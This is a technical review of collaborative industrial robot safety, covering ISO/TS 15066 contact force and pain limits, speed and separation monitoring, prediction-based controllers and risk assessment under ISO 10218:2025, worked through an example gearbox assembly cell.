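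A measuring device can be much heavier than the body part it represents. The one in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) had a mass of 5.3 kg, nearly nine times the effective mass of a hand. Using that mass in the formula lowers the example cell's speed limit for a free hand from 1.35 to 0.53 m/s, so an integrator who measures with such a device may have to run the arm much more slowly than the calculation for a real hand allows.

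Kirschner and colleagues found that the formula can underestimate the force on a trapped hand. They ran four commercial cobots into a fixed device at the speed that should have produced 280 N according to the formula, with the hand treated as infinitely heavy. Near the base of the arm, all four exceeded that force, producing 289 to 427 N. When the contact was 10 to 20 cm farther out, the forces were 228 to 292 N. On a device set up to imitate a person's back, the forces were mostly lower than predicted. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the formula to estimate the force on a trapped hand.

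They also found that ISO/TS 15066 has conflicting definitions for short pinches. If the robot traps a hand but backs off within half a second, the contact is quasi-static under one definition because the hand can't recoil, while another suggests it is transient because it is brief. For one of the robots, a UR10e, the permitted speed was 1.25 m/s with the unmodified transient formula and 0.28 m/s when they allowed for the hand being trapped. They did not test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their device could withstand. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition classifies contact by whether the body part can recoil, which would put a short pinch under the stricter limit.

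Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a permissible speed by measurement for one contact point and one body part. At that rate, three contact points and two body parts take 5.2 hours, even after a minor change to the cell. They think this makes cobots uneconomical in workplaces that change often.

### The evidence on pain

ISO/TS 15066 rules out even slight injuries and sets the onset of pain as the limit for contact. Its pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. The force limits have a weaker basis, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from the literature.

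Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements on 112 people at 28 points on the body. To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that pressed a probe against the participant, who used a switch to end the test when they felt slight pain. To imitate impacts, a pendulum struck the same point repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the participant said stop. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up before an impact. Nobody was injured. The tests left out the neck muscle because physicians feared harming the nerves beneath it.

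For a blunt impact, the team proposes a limit of 250 N on the back of the hand and 110 N on the breastbone, where ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 N for both. In the example cell, this would lower the speed limit only slightly for a free hand, from 1.35 to 1.21 m/s, but from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s for the chest. The results broadly support doubling the force limits for transient contact. The limits for blunt impacts averaged 1.8 times those for pinching, although the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across body parts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also reports a typical ratio of about two.

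Behrens and colleagues set their pain limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, following ISO/TS 15066's limits for pinching with a fairly sharp object. Three quarters of people would therefore feel at least slight pain by the time a contact reached the limit. The team also assumed a workforce that is 70% male. Women had lower thresholds in several body regions, so the same limits would hurt a larger share of workers in a factory with mostly female staff.

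The Mainz pressure values may be too high as well. Behrens and colleagues repeated that test on 11 people and found that the Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times their own. For the abdomen, the Mainz study reported 335 N/cm², compared with 49 N/cm² in the repeat. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points and found values only about 20% higher on average than those of Behrens and colleagues. The rough agreement between these two independent studies is a good reason to doubt the Mainz values, even though one of the studies tested only 11 people.

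Others want looser limits. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) suggest basing the limits on maximum bearable pain so that robots can work faster. They clamped 40 men in their twenties at 29 points on the body, first until pain began and then until the men could bear no more. For the upper quartile of participants, pain at the breastbone began at 50 N and became unbearable at 246 N, while ISO's limit is 140 N. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the figures were 96 and 460 N, and the limit is also 140 N. A few participants had redness or minor bruises, and none needed hospital treatment.

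Behrens and colleagues also ask whether the onset of pain is too strict a criterion, since early studies suggest that bruising or swelling takes about three times as much force. At that ratio, an impact on the back of the hand would start to injure at around 750 N, far above the current limit of 280 N. An impact on the breastbone would do so at around 330 N, only slightly above the same limit. Faster contact with hands may therefore be justified, but the chest limit already looks high. The factor of three rests on little evidence, as Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people. Results from healthy young men who can stop a test at any moment are also a poor guide to what a mixed workforce should have to tolerate all year.

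### Contact size and sharp tools

Zanella and colleagues multiply the pressure limit by the contact area to get a force limit, so doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that pain doesn't follow this rule. The team pressed aluminium squares with sides of 7, 14 and 24 mm against six points on the arms and hands of 11 men. At every point, the medium square needed the most force to cause pain. Just above the elbow, the average force was 20 N for the small square, 64 N for the medium one and 32 N for the large one.

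When Lucas and colleagues numbed the skin with an anaesthetic cream, participants tolerated more force from the small and large squares but not from the medium one, and the team doesn't yet know why. The sample was small and all male, and the operator applied the force by hand, knowing whether the skin was numb. The medium square is the standard probe in this field and was used in the Mainz study, so if the finding holds, limits measured with it could be too high for both smaller and larger contact surfaces.

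The limits do not cover very sharp objects, and under ISO/TS 15066, integrators should avoid such contact altogether. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that show why. Researchers mounted tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle on robots, mainly a KUKA LBR iiwa, and drove them into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Some controlled tests used a human arm. The tools cut and pierced deep into the soft tissue without collision detection, but the researchers observed no injuries when force and speed limiting was on.

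Collision detection is too slow for the first spike in force from a blunt impact, but it probably helped here because a blade takes longer to sink into soft tissue. The account by Hamrikova and colleagues gives no speeds or forces, so it doesn't show how close the successful tests came to causing injury. DLR's conditions for safe collaboration include tools without sharp edges as well as force sensing and limited speed and energy, so they don't allow a cobot to carry a knife even if it has good sensors.

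### When the robot changes its path

PFL has a clear advantage for a robot that infers intentions because a fixed speed limit applies regardless of what the robot infers. If the safety layer holds the example arm to 0.58 m/s and the worker unexpectedly reaches into its path for a retaining ring, the formula predicts about 120 N on the free hand.

But the integrator has measured only the contacts that the risk assessment listed for a known program. A robot that adapts can create contacts that weren't measured, even without exceeding its speed limit. Suppose the worker at the gearbox bench has pushed the arm down a few times, and the robot has learned to deliver the shaft lower. If the new path leaves only a few centimetres between the shaft and the bench, a hand that used to be free to recoil can now be trapped, and the appropriate speed limit drops from 1.35 to 0.15 m/s. If the robot learns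 to come closer while the worker is bending over the housing, it may hit the worker's face instead of a hand, and the limit is then 0.13 m/s.

The robot might also learn to turn the shaft so that the worker can grasp it more easily, which puts a narrow edge in front. At 1.0 m/s, the predicted force on a free hand is 207 N, which is within the force limit. Spread over 2 cm², that force produces a pressure of about 100 N/cm². On an edge of 0.5 cm², it produces 414 N/cm², which exceeds the 380 N/cm² limit for brief contact with the back of the hand.

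Frequent contact is another problem with robots that learn from pushes, because repeated loading can strain muscles and joints even if each contact is gentle. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standards give little coverage to sustained contact, such as guiding a robot arm by hand or carrying a part together with a robot.

One response is to measure again after each change. Each round takes 5.2 hours, so a robot whose model changes once a week would take up most of a working day every week, and re-measuring would be unworkable for one that updates its model several times during a single push. Hartmann and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually replace many of the measurements, but with errors of up to 147 N for trapped hands, that still seems far off. Kirschner and colleagues suggest maps of measured forces at different speeds and positions, which would suit an adapting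 robot better because they aren't tied to one path.

The more practical response is to let the robot adapt only within fixed bounds, and to measure the worst contacts possible inside them. The bounds have to cover everything that the contact limits depend on:

- Space: the safety layer keeps the arm and the part away from the worker's head, and far enough from the bench that a hand can't be trapped. The robot then can't place a shaft directly into a housing on the bench, unless it slows to a crawl for the last few centimetres.
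- Speed: with the head out of reach and no trapping points, the chest sets the limit at 0.58 m/s. A movement of 0.6 m then takes 1.0 s, compared with 0.6 s at the planned handover speed. If a hand could be trapped anywhere along the way, it would take 4 s.
- Tool: the gripper and the way it holds each part stay as tested, with rounded or padded edges. The robot can't learn a new grip or pick up a part that nobody has assessed.
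- Posture: the arm keeps to joint positions for which the integrator has measured the force. This leaves fewer ways around the worker, and finding such ways is much of what a predictive planner is for.

The learning software must not be able to alter these bounds. The 2025 edition requires integrators to protect safety settings against unauthorised changes and to use checksums, which show whether the settings still match those tested. Integrators must also state the contact areas and effective masses in the instruction handbook, and those figures remain valid while the robot learns if the bounds stay fixed.

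Zanella and colleagues calculated how much such caution lowers the speed limit for a Franka arm without a tool or payload. If the arm's controller accounts for posture and no body part can be trapped, the average limit is 2.2 m/s for contact with a hand and 1.5 m/s for the chest. If the system can't identify which body part the arm might hit or whether it could be trapped, and uses the simple rule for the robot's mass, the limit is 0.10 m/s everywhere, which is 5% of the limit for a hand that can't be trapped.

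They would recover the lost speed by using cameras to identify the body part at risk and having the controller choose the limit to match. They say most factories don't do this, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough. It would also give up the advantage of a limit that doesn't depend on the robot's inferences. Suppose a model predicts that only the worker's hand will come within reach, and the example arm speeds up to 1.35 m/s. If the worker leans in instead, the arm could hit their chest with about 650 N, more than twice the limit. A model that chooses the limit performs a safety function, so it would have to be as reliable as any other safety function.

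Measuring the worker's distance is a less risky way to regain speed because it doesn't require guessing what the worker will do. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that most PFL methods assume contact is always possible and slow the robot even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers therefore use PFL only at close range and switch to speed and separation monitoring when the worker is farther away.

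## Speed and separation monitoring: stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) avoids contact by keeping the gap between worker and arm above the protective separation distance. This distance is how far the worker and arm could move toward each other while the arm comes to a stop, plus margins for what the sensors miss.

ISO/TS 15066 calculates the distance as a sum. In the example cell, it comes to just over a metre:

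| Term | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker's travel until the arm is at rest | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Arm's travel during the reaction time | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | from the cell's data | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | depends on the sensor | 0.10 m |
| Uncertainty in the positions of worker and arm | depends on the sensor | 0.05 m |
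| Protective separation distance | | 1.04 m |

The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor responds. With a light curtain, fingers can slip between the beams before the rest of the hand breaks one. Ding and colleagues give the allowance for a light curtain as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain with d = 26.5 would need the 0.10 m in the table.

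Nearly all of the position uncertainty comes from locating the worker. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of a typical industrial arm at better than 1 mm, whereas radar, laser scanners and cameras can misplace a person by a few centimetres.

Every extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation distance in the example cell, because the worker and the arm both keep moving. This matters for any system that runs a neural network on camera images before it responds. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the delay in such a system by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the arm took to slow down. They repeated this for five minutes per network and used the longest delay. The longest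 delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

Some published separation distances are much shorter than a metre. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a UR10e, using a reaction time of 4 ms and a stopping distance of 0.05 m. The calculation leaves out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about where the person is. It also assumes that the arm stops from 5 m/s within 0.1 s, but an arm braking at a constant rate would travel 0.25 m in that time, not 0.05 m. Using 0.25 m as the stopping distance, with no other changes, raises the separation distance to 0.44 m.

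### The assumed walking speed

The worker's speed of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, comes from ISO 13855, the standard for how far from a hazard to place safeguards. According to Ding and colleagues, the standard uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Bricher and Müller apply 1.6 m/s when the gap is more than 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s when it is less. Some researchers use 2.0 m/s throughout, as in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*. In the example cell, that would raise the distance from 1.04 to 1.20 m.

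ISO (2010) describes these speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but excludes running, jumping and falling, so the usual label "worst case" is inaccurate. A worker running at 3 m/s would need a gap of 1.60 m, and someone who trips towards the arm may also move faster than the formula assumes.

Still, a fixed speed, like a fixed contact limit, has the advantage of not depending on who the worker is or what they are doing. It protects a visitor from the next line as well as the person whose habits the robot has learned. The number of people also matters, and Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires the instruction handbook to state it for SSM, along with the stopping distances.

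ISO/TS 15066 requires the fixed value only if the system doesn't monitor the person's speed. A system that does can use the measured speed instead. This makes prediction useful, because the formula must cover the worker's movement over the next 0.4 s and the measurement only describes their current movement.

### When the predictor says the worker is leaving

Suppose the worker at the gearbox bench has seated the bearing and turned away towards the torque wrench. A model predicts that they will keep moving away, so the system drops the worker's travel from the required separation distance, which leaves 0.40 m. The arm then brings in the shaft at 1.0 m/s.

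When the gap is down to 0.40 m, the worker remembers the retaining ring and turns back at 1.6 m/s. The system detects this at once and begins an emergency stop. During the 0.1 s reaction time, the worker and arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, which closes 0.26 m of the gap. The arm then brakes at about 3.3 m/s², but the remaining 0.14 m closes in another 0.06 s. They collide about 0.16 s after the worker turned, with the arm still moving at about 0.81 m/s.

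The speed limit for contact with the chest was 0.58 m/s, so the arm is 40% too fast. That limit also assumes that the person is standing still. Here the worker and arm meet at a combined 2.4 m/s, for which the spring model gives a force of about 1,160 N, four times the 280 N limit. SSM can't reduce the worker's speed, which is two thirds of the total, but it is supposed to ensure that the arm has stopped before contact.

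The calculation overestimates the risk by assuming that a person can reverse direction instantly, but it also ignores sensor error by treating the whole 0.40 m as a real gap. If the sensor places the worker 0.05 m too far away and misses 0.10 m of an outstretched arm, only 0.25 m is left, and contact occurs before the brakes begin to act.

Even a good predictor could make this mistake every working day. If the model is right 99 times in 100 and the system relies on it 200 times a shift, the system will wrongly leave the worker's travel out of the separation distance about twice a shift. Most of those errors would not lead to contact, because the worker would happen to move some other way or the arm would be elsewhere. But a model that can shorten the distance is still part of the safety function, as is one that chooses the speed limit for contact.

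Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is awkward to test when the controller predicts where the operator will be. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a protocol for checking SSM systems, allows for such controllers, which update the protective separation distance to match their predictions. A high-speed camera helps to check that the actual gap stays above the updated distance. This test would detect an arm that came closer than the calculated distance, but it would reveal an error in the calculation only if the person in the test did something the model had not predicted.

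### What the worst-case assumption costs

Engineers accept these difficulties because the worker's travel makes up 62% of the distance in the example cell. Turning the formula round gives the highest speed the arm may have at each gap, assuming that it always brakes equally hard:

| Gap between worker and arm | Highest permitted speed |
| --- | --- |
| 1.04 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.64 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.3 m/s |
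| 0.40 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.31 m or less | 0 |

People at a bench work at about arm's length from their parts, so the lower rows apply for much of the day. At 0.31 m, the arm isn't allowed to move, so a robot relying on SSM alone can't hand a shaft directly to a worker. If the system could establish with certainty that the worker was leaving, the arm could move at 1.0 m/s with a gap of 0.40 m, nearly seven times the speed allowed under the worst-case assumption.

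Real cells often stop the robot more than the formula requires. Faroni and colleagues point out that many use fixed zones, or only detect whether anyone is present, instead of calculating a speed for each distance between person and robot. A zone wide enough for full speed may also reach into an aisle. Everyone who walks past then causes a stop, a restart and a slow return to speed, even if they are not working with the robot.

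*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what cobots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

The arm can recover some of the lost speed without predicting anyone's movement if it slows to a permissible contact speed instead of stopping. In the example cell, braking from 1.0 to 0.58 m/s takes about 0.13 s instead of the 0.3 s needed to stop, and the required distance falls from 1.04 to 0.71 m. This assumes that the arm can't reach the worker's head or trap a hand. Bricher and Müller built such a system around a KUKA LBR iiwa arm, with a neural network that locates the worker's body parts in camera images. It shortened a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They describe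 it as a feasibility study, not a certified system. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which the robot predicts the person's movement over a short time to steer around them and relies on contact limits if they collide anyway.

Better knowledge of the robot also helps. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller that continually recalculates the safety zone from the arm's dynamics and how quickly it can stop. The controller cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, though mostly under laboratory conditions. Other methods calculate every position that the worker and the arm could reach before the arm stops. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that these methods let an arm keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, provided the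 system can measure the person's pose continuously. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.2 m in an eighth of a second, so the arm must move slowly or stop very quickly.

### Predicting from acceleration

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed walking speed with a prediction based on the worker's acceleration, and this prediction changes the safety distance itself. They argue that this is now practical because sensor makers have begun to sell systems with certified real-time tracking of people.

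A control barrier function assigns a number, h, to every state of the system. The state counts as safe as long as h is zero or more. The controller may then only choose commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a constant that the engineer sets. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so the arm can approach the boundary but should not cross it. Parma and colleagues used a γ of 9.65 per second in one of their controllers. With h at 0.10 m, it may fall by at most 0.97 m/s, and with h at 0.01 m, by at most 0.10 m/s. A larger γ lets the arm come close to the boundary before it reacts, while a smaller one makes it brake earlier.

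Here h is the smallest gap there would be if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus a required minimum. The controller recalculates h 500 times a second. The calculation assumes that the arm holds its speed during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate, while the worker's acceleration towards or away from the arm stays constant. The gap may be smallest before the arm stops, for instance if the worker is about to back away, so the calculation also checks the moments when the two are moving at the same speed.

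Suppose the worker in the example cell is approaching at 1.6 m/s but slowing at 4 m/s², as if about to stop at the bench. Over 0.4 s they would cover 0.32 m instead of 0.64 m, so the arm could keep its full speed until the gap was 0.72 m. If the worker was only hesitating between two steps and carries on at 1.6 m/s, the arm hits them after 0.30 s, while moving at about 0.32 m/s. That is below the speed limit for the chest but not for the face. Misjudging how quickly a worker is slowing is therefore a less serious error than assuming they have left.

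Measuring acceleration is harder than measuring position. With a camera at 30 frames a second, a 1 cm error in the latest frame looks like an acceleration of 9 m/s², nearly that of a falling object. Software can smooth the measurements, but smoothing takes time, and every 0.1 s of delay adds 0.26 m to the required separation distance in the example cell.

Parma and colleagues compared a standard SSM controller with two that use the barrier function. One barrier-function controller can leave its planned path freely to avoid the worker. The other mainly adjusts its speed and can leave the path only within set bounds. Each controller moved parts in simulation for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours.

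| Controller | Laps completed | Points on the path reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SSM, fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier function, limited deviation | 789 | 92.91% |

Standard SSM took about six minutes per lap, compared with 19 seconds for the barrier function with limited deviation. The free controller was even faster but missed over a third of its points and swung into the worker's area.

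The nineteenfold gain reflects the baseline as much as the prediction. With the settings Parma and colleagues chose, the standard controller stops whenever anyone is within 0.49 m and can't go around them. The controllers with the barrier function used less pessimistic assumptions about the worker's motion and could also leave the path. The comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. Doing so would require testing a controller that could make detours but still assumed a worker speed of 1.6 m/s.

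The simulations replayed a recording of human movement, so the person could not flinch, step back or lean in when the arm came close. Parma and colleagues also ran the controllers on a real UR10e hung from the ceiling, with a camera tracking a person live, but did not state how many people took part. The calculated gap sometimes fell below the required minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved faster than estimated and the arm could not brake or reverse quickly enough. The arm usually backed away soon afterwards.

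Parma and colleagues conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee holds only if the worker moves as assumed and the arm can carry out the commands the formula requires. At least one of those conditions failed in the live test. Their remedy is to increase the required minimum distance, which cancels some of the reduction that prediction had allowed. They hope that probabilistic forecasts of human movement will eventually allow a smaller margin.

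The controller also failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of its cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and then repeated its previous command. A repeated command lasts only 2 ms, which is harmless unless failures cluster when the worker is moving fastest.

### Setting zones from where people walk

Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA use data on workers much more cautiously. Their November 2026 method keeps the 1.6 m/s assumption and predicts only how often people will enter a zone of a given size. An engineer uses the result to choose the zone's size when setting up the cell.

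A larger zone lets the arm move faster, but more people walk into it. If the example cell's zone shrank by 17%, from 1.04 to 0.86 m, the arm would have to slow from 1.0 to 0.79 m/s, and a 0.6 m movement would take 0.16 s longer. If each stop and restart takes 5 s, avoiding one stop makes up for about 30 of these slower movements. A smaller zone would therefore save time next to a busy aisle but waste it in a quiet corner.

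Bajrami and colleagues mount a camera unit at a cell for several shifts to find out which kind of cell it is. The unit estimates each person's pose, projects their position onto the floor and labels them as working at the cell or passing through. The software then replays the recorded movements against each candidate zone, counts the stops the zone would have caused, and adds the time lost by running at a lower speed. It recommends the zone with the smallest total loss. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation, and the new zone must pass the usual acceptance tests before use.

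Bajrami and colleagues tried the method in two production cells at two companies. Workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered the rest of the zone. For one cell, the software proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average over the test period. Most of the data is unpublished because of confidentiality agreements, and the researchers call the figures indicative. With only two cells, other changes on the shop floor could account for part of the gain.

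The method assumes that people will keep moving as they did during the recording, but once a zone shrinks, workers may take a shorter route past the robot or put a parts trolley where the old boundary was. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has the same limitation. It recorded workers with a laser scanner while a robot made ten motors, then replayed the data to compare the downtime different safety strategies would have caused. For Bajrami and colleagues, however, a wrong forecast only means more stops than expected, because the camera has no connection to the safety system and the arm still has room to stop for someone who walks straight at it. The two companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

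Even so, no other company agreed to take part. Firms worried about data protection, and both participating companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a 9% gain is not enough incentive on its own, and that the method would be most useful while a cell is still being planned. They eventually want zones to adapt during operation, but the camera system would then have to meet the reliability requirements for safety functions.

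### Predicting the slowdown

Firms need to know how long a job will take, but a robot that slows down whenever someone comes near has no fixed cycle time. Calculating the slowdown from the standard doesn't work well, because each integrator sets up the zones differently after a risk assessment. In December 2025, Faroni and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn a cell's slowdown rules from records of where the robot and the worker were and how fast the robot was moving. Their method predicts what the safety system will do without changing it.

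They first trained networks on 1,000 simulated runs of a box-moving task. The simulation software had no model of a person, so a humanoid robot on wheels stood in for the worker, with some random variation in its path. The arm stopped when this figure was within 1.2 m, sped up in steps as the distance grew, and ran at full speed beyond 2.4 m.

Given accurate positions, a simple network estimated the current speed with a typical error of about 2% of full speed. When the worker's measured position was off by around 5 cm, the error rose to 4 or 5%. To predict the speed at a later moment, the network also needed data on where the worker and the robot were heading, and its typical error was about 7%. More complex networks designed to learn patterns over time had errors of 27 to 28%, probably because they had too little training data.

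The team then recorded 90 minutes of a real packing task with a human operator. The network accurately predicted the robot's average speed over the next 14 and 19 seconds. But the operator pressed a button to signal each goal, so the system didn't have to infer it. At the gearbox bench, the worker would have to press a button before each reach, or an intention model would have to infer the goal, which would add errors of its own. The recording also covers only one operator, so it can't show how well the network would cope with a colleague who works differently.

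A wrong prediction here only wastes time, because the zones still slow and stop the arm. For example, if the network predicts that the worker will lean over the housing for the next 14 s but they step back after 3 s, the robot may have gone to fetch a cover when it could have delivered the shaft.

Faroni and colleagues plan to use the predictions to choose the robot's next task, which could affect safety indirectly. Such a planner would favour tasks that keep the arm just outside the zones where it has to slow down. The rules permit this, but it makes the cell more dependent on the boundaries being right. If an integrator has drawn a boundary 10 cm too close to the arm, a robot with a fixed program may seldom work near it, but one that has learned where the slowdown begins may work along it all day.

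## Risk assessment under ISO 10218:2025 for a robot that adapts

Before anyone starts work in a robot cell, integrators carry out a risk assessment and use it to set the cell's safety zones and speed limits. The assessment describes who will use the cell, what they and the robot will do, and how that could hurt someone. If the robot keeps learning after the integrator leaves, part of that description concerns behaviour the robot hasn't learned yet.

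### From the 2006 standard to the 2025 edition

ISO published Part 1 of ISO 10218 for robot makers in 2006. In 2011 it revised Part 1 and added Part 2 for integrators. The 2011 edition named four methods of protecting people who share a space with a robot but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, gave no details on implementing them. ISO/TS 15066 supplied them in 2016, including the contact limits and the formula for the protective separation distance. It had less authority than a standard, and integrators had to work from both documents.

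The 2025 edition brings most of that material into Part 2. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, counts 223 pages in the new Part 2, up from 72. The formula for the separation distance is now binding. Three of the four protection methods remain. The fourth, holding the robot still when a person is nearby, has become an ordinary safety function called monitored standstill.

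The 2011 edition explained how to assess risk and supplied checklists. The 2025 edition refers integrators to ISO 12100 for the process and specifies the inputs they must use. Under ISO 12100, the assessor sets the limits of the machine (who uses it, for what, in what space and for how long), lists the hazards within those limits, estimates each risk from the severity and likelihood of harm, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the assessor tries to design the hazard out, then adds safeguards, and relies on warnings and instructions only for the remaining risk. A new safeguard can create new hazards, so the assessor repeats the process.

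Integrators must now consider 22 types of task instead of 10. The list covers the whole life of the cell, including commissioning, changes to the application, software integration and disposal. For a collaborative application, integrators must also assess possible contacts between robot and worker, including the force, the pressure and whether a body part could be trapped. Part 2 also covers misuse, but only if it is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator" (ISO, 2025).

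Checksums cover the safety settings, so even raising a speed limit from 0.58 to 0.60 m/s produces a code that does not match the one recorded at sign-off.

### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the manipulator weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II. The safety functions of a Class II robot must reach PL d or SIL 2, the comparable grade in IEC 62061, while those of a Class I robot need only reach PL b or SIL 1. PL b means between 3 and 10 dangerous failures per million hours. For a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year, the yearly chance of such a failure is between about 1 in 170 and 1 in 50 at PL b, compared with 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 at PL d.

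The lower requirement makes sense because 50 N is below even the 65 N contact limit for the face, so a failure is unlikely to do much harm unless the robot holds something sharp. A Class I arm would also suit online learning, since the hardware limits what any learned behaviour can do. But it would need 2.4 s for a 0.6 m handover that takes 0.6 s at 1.0 m/s. The arm in the example cell is Class II because its 20 kg of moving parts and its speed both exceed the Class I thresholds.

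The 2011 edition also required redundancy in safety functions by default, but the 2025 edition dropped this requirement. An engineer writing in ELE Times welcomes the change because, in complex technology, systematic failures are a bigger concern than random hardware faults. A systematic failure comes from the design, so every copy shares it. If a worker reaches for a dropped screw and the intention model predicts a reach towards bin A, a second computer running the same model will make the same mistake.

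### How assessors estimate risk

Scoring a risk takes judgement, and Hamrikova and colleagues report that assessors rely mostly on experience, brainstorming and checklists. They also find fault with more elaborate methods. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken components, so it should suit a robot that adapts, and researchers have extended it to decisions made while a system is running. But its results depend heavily on the analyst, and one team found a full analysis so time-consuming that they covered only part of their system. A scoring method designed for human-robot assembly uses estimates on scales from 1 to 10 in place of missing accident data, which makes assessors more likely to disagree.

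These criticisms of methods don't show how often integrators assess a real cell incorrectly. Hamrikova and colleagues partly blame an inadequate risk assessment for one clear failure, in which a robot arm at a chess tournament in Moscow broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The arm had a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect people, and its designers had not allowed for unpredictable behaviour by a child. The accident is weak evidence about factories, though, because ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover robots that the public can reach.

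In September 2026, Hamrikova and colleagues proposed a hybrid method that combines four techniques:

- Hierarchical task analysis breaks the work into steps and marks the critical ones, such as those in a shared space or near the gripper.
- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "early", "late", "reverse" and "other than" to each critical step, to find out how it could go wrong.
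- A failure analysis scores each deviation from 1 to 10 for severity and from 1 to 10 for likelihood, then multiplies the two.
- A risk matrix sorts the results. Scores of 3 to 9 are low, 10 to 25 moderate, 26 to 49 increased and 50 to 79 high. From 80 upwards, work must stop.

Contact above the biomechanical limits always has a severity score of at least 7. Any hazard with a severity score of 7 or more is rated at least "increased", however unlikely it is, and the integrator must then take further measures.

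The team demonstrated the method on a simulated cell in which a worker and an ABB arm assemble children's skateboards. They estimated likelihoods by expert judgement and left out maintenance and refilling parts, which a real integrator must include. They call the study an illustration, not a complete assessment. The study can't show whether two integrators would reach the same scores, but the scales are explicit enough to try on the gearbox bench.

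### The gearbox bench with a fixed program

One trained adult works at the bench. The robot handles four parts in a fixed order, holds each in one way and brings it along one path to one delivery point. Besides assembly, the tasks include refilling trays, clearing dropped parts, cleaning, repairs and changing the program. The integrator should foresee that the worker will reach across the path for a retaining ring, lean over the housing while the robot is bringing the shaft, and occasionally put the parts tray on the wrong side.

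The worst hazard comes at the end of a delivery, when the shaft descends towards the bench and could trap a hand. At 1.0 m/s, the spring model predicts a force of about 950 N, nearly seven times the 140 N limit. A crushed hand with possible permanent damage scores 8 for severity on the scales of Hamrikova and colleagues. The likelihood score is 5, because a hand under a descending part is a known scenario that the integrator can expect during the life of the cell. Multiplying the two scores gives 40, which is an "increased" risk.

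The integrator therefore slows the arm to 0.08 m/s for the last 5 cm, which adds about half a second to each delivery. This reduces the predicted force to 76 N. The true force would stay within the limit even if it were 50% higher than predicted, which is about the largest excess Kirschner and colleagues measured. The worst plausible injury is now a light abrasion, with a severity of 2. The likelihood is still 5, so the score is 10, at the bottom of the "moderate" band. Elsewhere, the integrator limits the arm to 0.58 m/s, keeps its path clear of other trapping points, and places the delivery points where the worker's head can't reach them.

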